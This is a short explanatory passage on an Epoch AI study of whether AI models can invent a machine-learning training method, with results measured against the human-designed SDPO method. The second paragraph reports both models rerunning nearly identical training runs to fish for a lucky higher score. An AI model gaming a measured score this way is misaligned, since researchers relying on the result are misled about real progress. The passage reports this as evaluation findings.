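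Models did much worse when Epoch AI, a research group, tested them on machine-learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

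Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating runs was an easier way to raise the measured score than finding good ideas.

Checking whether an idea has worked is easier in mathematics than in training research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar distinction between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended research. A proof checker gives a definite answer with little compute, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep trying. If each training run took 10 hours of GPU time, Epoch's budget would allow only 300 runs, and each result would vary somewhat by chance.

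Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and neither matched the original method, so the lack of a human example was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.
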